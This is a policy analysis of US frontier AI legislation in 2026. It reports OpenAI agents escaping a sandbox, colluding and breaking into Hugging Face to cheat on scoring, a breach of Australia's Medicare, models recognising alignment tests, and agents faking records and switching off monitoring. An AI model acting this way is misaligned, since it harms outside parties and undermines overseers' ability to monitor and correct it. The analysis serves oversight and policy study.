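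The 203 state lawmakers who sent Congress a letter on 16 June were unusually evenly split by party, with 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They predicted that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court," Broadband Breakfast reports. Their fear was reasonable because the line between developing a model and deploying it is blurry. If a state barred chatbots from encouraging self-harm, a company could argue that it could comply only by retraining its model, and that the state was therefore regulating development.

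Obernolte and Trahan responded by splitting the draft into separate bills and making the preemption in the frontier bill much narrower. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from putting new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them;
- outside audits and verification of that work;
- reports of safety incidents to government.

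States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies and people who use AI, their protections for children, and control over their own purchases. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act as the kind of laws Section 9 targets.

In other respects, Section 9 goes further than the June draft. Its ban on state rules never expires and would take effect as soon as the bill became law, while the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor would start a year later. For up to a year, developers might have no legal duty to follow a framework. The ban on state incident reporting covers AI models of any size, including those too small to be covered by the federal reporting requirement. If officials raised the computing threshold, more models would be exempt from both state and federal incident reporting.

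The July bill also dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers. But Section 9 doesn't mention whistleblowers, so the state protections in California and Illinois would probably survive.

The narrower version gained the support of some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the June draft, now supports the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety rules, called it "meaningfully better" than the draft, in a press release archived by Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI, liked its auditing provisions but still wanted changes. Trahan's office chose these quotations, so they don't show what safety groups think overall.

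### Trahan's rewrite and Obernolte's position

On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses, Trahan released a new summary that replaces Section 9's ceiling with a floor, so that the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective, Broadband Breakfast reports. She has not released the full text. The new version would also require more incident reporting, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. Developers would have to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build its own successors largely without people. The state frontier laws don't address this directly.

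Obernolte had not signed on by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. When he introduced the bill, he said it would give developers "clear rules of the road," and his office described it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. A floor can't prevent that patchwork, because California or Illinois could add requirements at any time.

His argument is stronger than critics of preemption usually admit. Under the July bill, companies would accept audits, outside assessments and emergency orders in exchange for a single set of rules. If the federal law set only a floor, they would have to follow both the new federal rules and the state ones. A Republican who had spent months promoting the exchange to his party would then have little left to offer.

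Trahan can reply that Congress seldom updates its laws, while the models change every few weeks. A permanent ceiling would lock in what legislators understood in 2026, with thresholds that can only rise. Industry also overstates how much a floor would burden frontier developers, because the three state laws are so similar that a company meeting the federal duties would already do most of what they require.

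A federal floor would leave courts with some difficult comparisons. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is clearly weaker than a 72-hour deadline, but it's harder to say whether a state law with a stricter audit and lower fines is more protective. Trahan could avoid some of this difficulty by having courts compare individual provisions rather than whole laws.

### Rival proposals

Several other members of Congress have their own plans. The table goes roughly from the plan that would give the government the least power over models to the one that would give it the most. Crowell & Moring describes all the rival plans.

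| Proposal | Sponsor | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy framework | Sen. Maria Cantwell (D) | Require prompt reports of serious safety and security incidents |
| SAFE AI Act, part of a wider framework | Sen. Mark Warner (D) | Test and verify models through a process led by NIST |
| FRONTIER Act | Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
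| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Ted Lieu (D) | Require a way to shut systems down, and order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders (I) and Rep. Greg Casar (D) | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists |

Cantwell's list of incidents includes loss of control over AI agents, dangerous hacking abilities, failures of important safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement. Reporting these incidents would inform the government but wouldn't give it the power to intervene. Incident reporting is also the easiest part of any frontier bill to pass. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits.

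Warner released his framework in July. Its strictness depends on whether a company could still sell a model that failed NIST's tests. If testing became a condition of release, the White House would probably object, because it opposes mandatory licensing. Warner would also ban software meant to bypass AI safety controls. The ban would need an exception for researchers, who use the same tools to find weaknesses before criminals do.

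Lieu's kill switch is easy to defend, because a company that can't turn off its own model probably shouldn't be running it, and building the switch should cost little compared with training. But the Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown only after a system had caused a catastrophic incident, whereas an order under the FRONTIER Act could come before the harm. The switch would also work only on computers that the company controls, so it wouldn't affect stolen weights, open models already downloaded, or a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

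The Sanders and Casar bill, from September, goes much further than the others and would ban superintelligence. Its supporters can argue that fines and audits are useless against a system nobody can control, so the only safe time to act is before someone builds it. But the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If meeting any one criterion is enough, the ban would cover models that people use today. The libertarian magazine Reason made that objection in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

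Some supporters of the bill are working on narrower bans. Reason reports that Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the Sanders and Casar bill, plans to prohibit models capable of such self-improvement until Congress has put safeguards in place, and to create criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems. A narrower ban would be easier to defend, but it would still have to distinguish AI systems that design their successors from those that help engineers write code.

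Two other bills would rely on lawsuits rather than regulators. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators, and Trahan has a similar bill in the House. The administration may find these bills the easiest to accept, because Vance prefers liability to new regulators.

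### What the White House and companies want from a bill

In its March framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard," Broadband Breakfast reports. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would set a national standard, but not a light one. Trahan's floor would neither set a national standard nor keep the burden light.

The trade group CCIA is in a similar position. Its president, Matt Schruers, welcomed the White House framework but warned against an "overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk." In July, Trahan's office quoted nine organizations praising the FRONTIER Act, and CCIA was not among them.

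OpenAI and Anthropic already support mandatory outside audits. But the emergency orders conflict with OpenAI's June view that regulators shouldn't decide on deployment, and they lack the court approval that Anthropic suggested as a protection.

Support for a power to halt models also comes from outside the AI industry and its critics. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to stop the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. It also wants mandatory incident reports and liability rules.

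### Prospects in the new Congress

Obernolte told a conference in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. By the time he spoke, the House Science Committee had approved eleven bills containing other parts of the June draft, but none had reached the floor. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January.

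The next Congress will be friendlier to regulation but not necessarily to this bill. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own framework instead of Trahan's deal with Obernolte. That may be one reason she is moving toward her party's position. House Democrats also disagree over who would write an AI bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

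Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House, enough to pass a bill there alone, but their 56 senators would need four Republican votes to get past a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, or at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. The Sanders and Casar bill therefore has almost no chance. A bill on incident reports and audits has a much better chance, because Republicans have already sponsored both measures. A new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members, also has a Republican co-chair, Nathaniel Moran of Texas.

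The hardest question is still what happens to state law, and Democrats have less reason to compromise on it than they did in June. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January whether or not Congress acts, and Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, so more state laws are likely. That puts pressure on companies, which may accept stricter federal duties in exchange for a single standard before state laws diverge. Trahan's June draft offered a compromise, a ceiling that would expire after a few years, but state lawmakers and her own party's AI commission opposed it.

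## How the stated goals compare with the safety concerns

Trump says he wants to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect it from attack. Order 14409, his June 2026 order on testing, is meant to harden computer systems, stop adversaries from stealing American technology, and build up the country's AI abilities. These goals focus on dangers from hackers and foreign governments, so they don't fit very well with concerns about a model that deceives or escapes its own developer. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act focus on catastrophic risk from any source, so they cover more of the safety concerns.

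In the table, "covered" means a binding rule addresses the concern, and "voluntary" means companies can choose whether to address it. The last column shows what the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would do if Congress passed it.

| Concern | State laws | Order 14409 | The accord | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Partly covered | Voluntary | Voluntary | Covered |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Covered | Absent | Voluntary | Covered |
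| Loss of control | Partly covered | Absent | Voluntary | Covered |
| Theft of model weights | Partly covered | Absent | Absent | Covered |
| Deception of developers | Covered | Absent | Voluntary | Covered |
| Risky use inside the company | Covered | Absent | Voluntary | Covered |
| AI speeding up AI research | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Some of the entries listed as "covered" are covered only weakly. The state laws cover biological weapons only through each developer's own safety framework, and analysts for the California State Assembly noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. Loss of control and weight theft are only partly covered because companies have to plan for them but don't have to report an incident unless someone dies or is hurt.

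The administration's measures fall furthest short of its goals on the theft of model weights. Trump's order identifies theft by adversaries as a problem but contains no requirements or requests about how developers secure their weights. The accord doesn't mention weight security.

None of the four instruments directly addresses AI that speeds up AI research, though several politicians now want to address it. Trahan's November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would require disclosure, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, proposes banning systems that design more capable successors, according to Crowell & Moring.

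The accord lacks enforcement, but the companies that signed it called their controls "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone," whether or not the law requires them, in the text quoted by The Western Journal. They can therefore reasonably object to the details of a law that requires such controls, but less easily to the idea.

OpenAI also argues that releasing AI broadly makes it safer, because society can then adapt. Its leaders compare this to making cars safer through better roads and seat belt laws, the Los Angeles Times reports. Seat belt laws are mandatory, so the comparison somewhat favors regulation. The argument also doesn't apply to a model that the company hasn't released, and such a model caused most of the trouble in July.

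### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, agents running on those models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI traced most of the activity to a research model that it never meant to release. The company had not applied many of the safeguards that protect its public products, and its usual monitoring did not cover these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

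OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and one from Redwood Research (an AI safety group). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat on it. Agents often joined despite recognizing that the attack was unethical and outside their task, though a few refused.

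OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the May incident was, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI realized on 20 July that it was connected to the intrusion and said so publicly the next day.

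The outside inquiry was valuable but narrow. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. They excluded the company's own investigation and planned fixes from their scope, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. California's attorney general therefore had to open an investigation to ask what managers knew and when.

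### What each instrument would have required

The next table supposes that all four instruments had been in force before the break-in.

| | Testing beforehand | A report afterwards | A halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | No | Probably not | No |
| Order 14409 | No | No | No |
| The accord | No specific test, but a promise to monitor models in training | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | No government test, but an outside assessment of the safeguards | Probably, within 72 hours | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk |

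California's law was in force but didn't lead to a report of the hack. Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold," Mission Local reports. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading of the law seems too broad, because the exclusion covers only deception in tests designed to provoke it. The bigger obstacle to requiring a report was that nobody is known to have been hurt.

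The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use, and California's law has a similar rule. But a company can satisfy these rules with a poor plan.

Trump's order would not have helped even if OpenAI had cooperated fully. Government access applies to models a developer plans to release to trusted partners, so a model meant only for internal research would probably never enter the process. The order also instructs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but hacking crimes generally require intent, and no person directed this attack.

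Of the accord's promises, the one to prevent unintended hacking best fits the incident. Infosecurity Magazine connects this promise to incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, three of the signers. Anthropic had reported four cases of its own. But a company that breaks the promise doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company, except perhaps its auditor.

The FRONTIER Act would have done more. A licensed verification organization would have been judging OpenAI's safeguards, including those on models used only inside the company. The Commerce Secretary could have suspended internal use of the research model, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Probably no one could have shown such a risk in early July.

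Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill would have required yearly audits and a kill switch. An audit might have found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its most dangerous tests. A kill switch would have made little difference, because OpenAI could already stop its own tests but nobody realized it needed to. The same is true of the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

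### When the reporting clock starts

How useful the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have been depends on when the 72 hours started. If they started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack to its tests, the report would have been due on 23 July, two days after the company's public announcement.

Under the U.S. House text of the bill, the reporting period starts when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. An agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. If staff noticed that day and the event counted as a loss of control, the report would have been due on 29 May, six weeks before the agents obtained their first Hugging Face credentials. The Commerce Department could then have ordered an extra assessment of OpenAI's safeguards. The best argument for the bill's broad definition of an incident is that this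 early report might have prevented the later harm.

The drawback is the number of incidents that might have to be reported. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, argues that any model that breaks out of its test environment would count as a loss of control. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. If every one needed a report, a small office at Commerce might struggle to pick out the serious cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR suggests that companies log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. That would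 be a reasonable way to divide the work.

A breach in Australia shows another gap. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

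None of the four instruments would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The state laws probably would not have called for any report, because the breach isn't known to have hurt anyone. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have reported to Commerce in confidence, and the US government would have decided whether to warn Australia. OpenAI's proposal to notify the victims of break-ins would fill this gap.

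A duty to notify victims works only if the company knows about the breach. If OpenAI knew in June, such a duty could have meant Australia was notified about three months earlier. If OpenAI found the breach only later, while reviewing old records, the duty would have applied only from then, and the failure was in monitoring. A reporting law without a duty to monitor gives companies some incentive not to look for incidents, because they have to report only the ones they find.

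### Would rules cost the lead over China?

The administration's main argument against regulation is that it would help China. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance."

The American lead is small enough for delays to matter. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that China's best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public American model in early December. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Both estimates exclude American and Chinese labs' unreleased models.

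If the American lead is three months, a rule that held back every American model for 30 days would cut it to two months. The lead would shrink no further, because each later model would be delayed by the same 30 days.

A lead is especially valuable for defense because whoever has the better model can find and patch software flaws before attackers have a model good enough to exploit them. Chris Lehane of OpenAI expects persistent attacks from open models, many of them Chinese, and says "really superior models" will be needed to fend them off, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If he is right, slowing the best American models would leave hospitals and banks exposed for longer.

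The race with China is a stronger objection to a rule if the rule delays releases. The state laws require documents and reports, and a company can release a model on the day it publishes them. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require approval before release either, but its emergency orders could keep a model off the market for 135 days, longer than the entire three-month US lead. A general pause, as in the Sanders and Casar bill, would set US companies back further unless China paused too. The race is therefore a serious objection to a pause and a good reason to limit emergency powers, but a poor objection to incident reports.

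Accidents also cause delays. SB 53 has not required OpenAI to delay anything, but after the break-in the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI described "significant cost and delays to frontier research."

A lab with weak security could also lose its lead if someone stole its model. In July, OpenAI's AI agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. A foreign spy might use the same weaknesses to steal a model, which would give a rival months of progress at once. Rules requiring labs to secure their model weights would therefore serve the White House's goal of staying ahead.

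American companies are also racing one another. One Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leaders are in a position to ease off, and doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. A federal rule would help because every American developer would have to follow it. Chinese developers would not, so advocates of slowing down need either an agreement with Beijing or an American lead that they are willing to let shrink.

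### Weak tests and powerful incumbents

Other critics worry that Congress would write today's poor understanding of AI into law. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," KQED reports. A bad test with legal backing could do the same, because a company that passed could cite an official-looking result to anyone who doubted its model.

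The states mostly avoided this problem by not naming any tests, but this lets each company decide what its promises mean. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI said it had complied, according to Fortune (2026). They disagreed over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework.

The FRONTIER Act includes provisions meant to keep its standards current. Commerce would review the rules for safety frameworks every year, and it would have to revoke a verification organization's license if new technology made the organization's methods obsolete. But if the Commerce Secretary has published methods for assessing a danger, the Secretary would have to apply them before finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that did well on an outdated test could use the result in court to fight an order based on that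 finding.

The largest companies may gain more from writing the standards than from the cost of complying with them. Business Standard points out that the accord leaves best practices to its signers and specifies no common auditor or testing method. New York's law already requires large developers to explain how they build "industry consensus best practices" into their frameworks, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar provision. The practices six companies agree on in private could therefore become the standard for everyone else, including a well-funded newcomer.

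OpenAI has already helped fill the gap in federal policy. Khan (2026) notes in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the company's June proposal came while the federal government was still looking for an approach. OpenAI's involvement is not improper, and few people outside the labs know the technology as well, but it is a reason for Congress to give independent researchers and smaller developers a say in the standards.

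Parts of these bills don't suit the industry. The Washington Examiner reported that industry critics attacked the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act. Their resistance suggests that outside audits are not mainly a way to protect the biggest developers, although it may have come from smaller companies.

### How much a test can show

AI models are tested for what they can do and for how they will behave. A model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over. The UK government's AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

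This makes good results difficult to interpret. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the same institute replayed a test in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so they may be safer, or they may have behaved better because they recognised the test. Bad results are easier to interpret, because a model that misbehaves when it suspects a test has still misbehaved.

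Recognition matters less for tests of ability, because a model can't fake a skill it doesn't have, though it could hide one by underperforming on purpose. Tests that give one agent one task can also miss what many agents can do together. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents at OpenAI reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

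Results also depend heavily on the conditions of the test. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. If a hypothetical model did something dangerous in 20% of trials without those protections, a hundredfold reduction would bring that to 0.2%. Officials who ran 100 trials of the protected version would then have about an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. They would be right that the product was much safer, but could still miss the danger inside the lab.

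Testing can itself be dangerous, as the break-in showed, and CAISI also often tests models with reduced safeguards. A law that required more of these tests without specifying how to contain the models might cause more break-ins.

For these reasons, passing a test would be a weak basis for regulation on its own. Testing is still worth requiring because it can reveal a dangerous ability before release, but a law also needs rules that don't depend on a model behaving the same way outside tests. Monitoring models during real use is the obvious option, and OpenAI's finding that its current monitoring system would have raised an alert in July is encouraging.

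Monitoring has its own weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the records the researchers checked, apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than people. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press. Companies therefore need to keep some records where their models can't alter them, and outside auditors need to check that they do. Auditors in Illinois will check this only if the developer's framework promises it.
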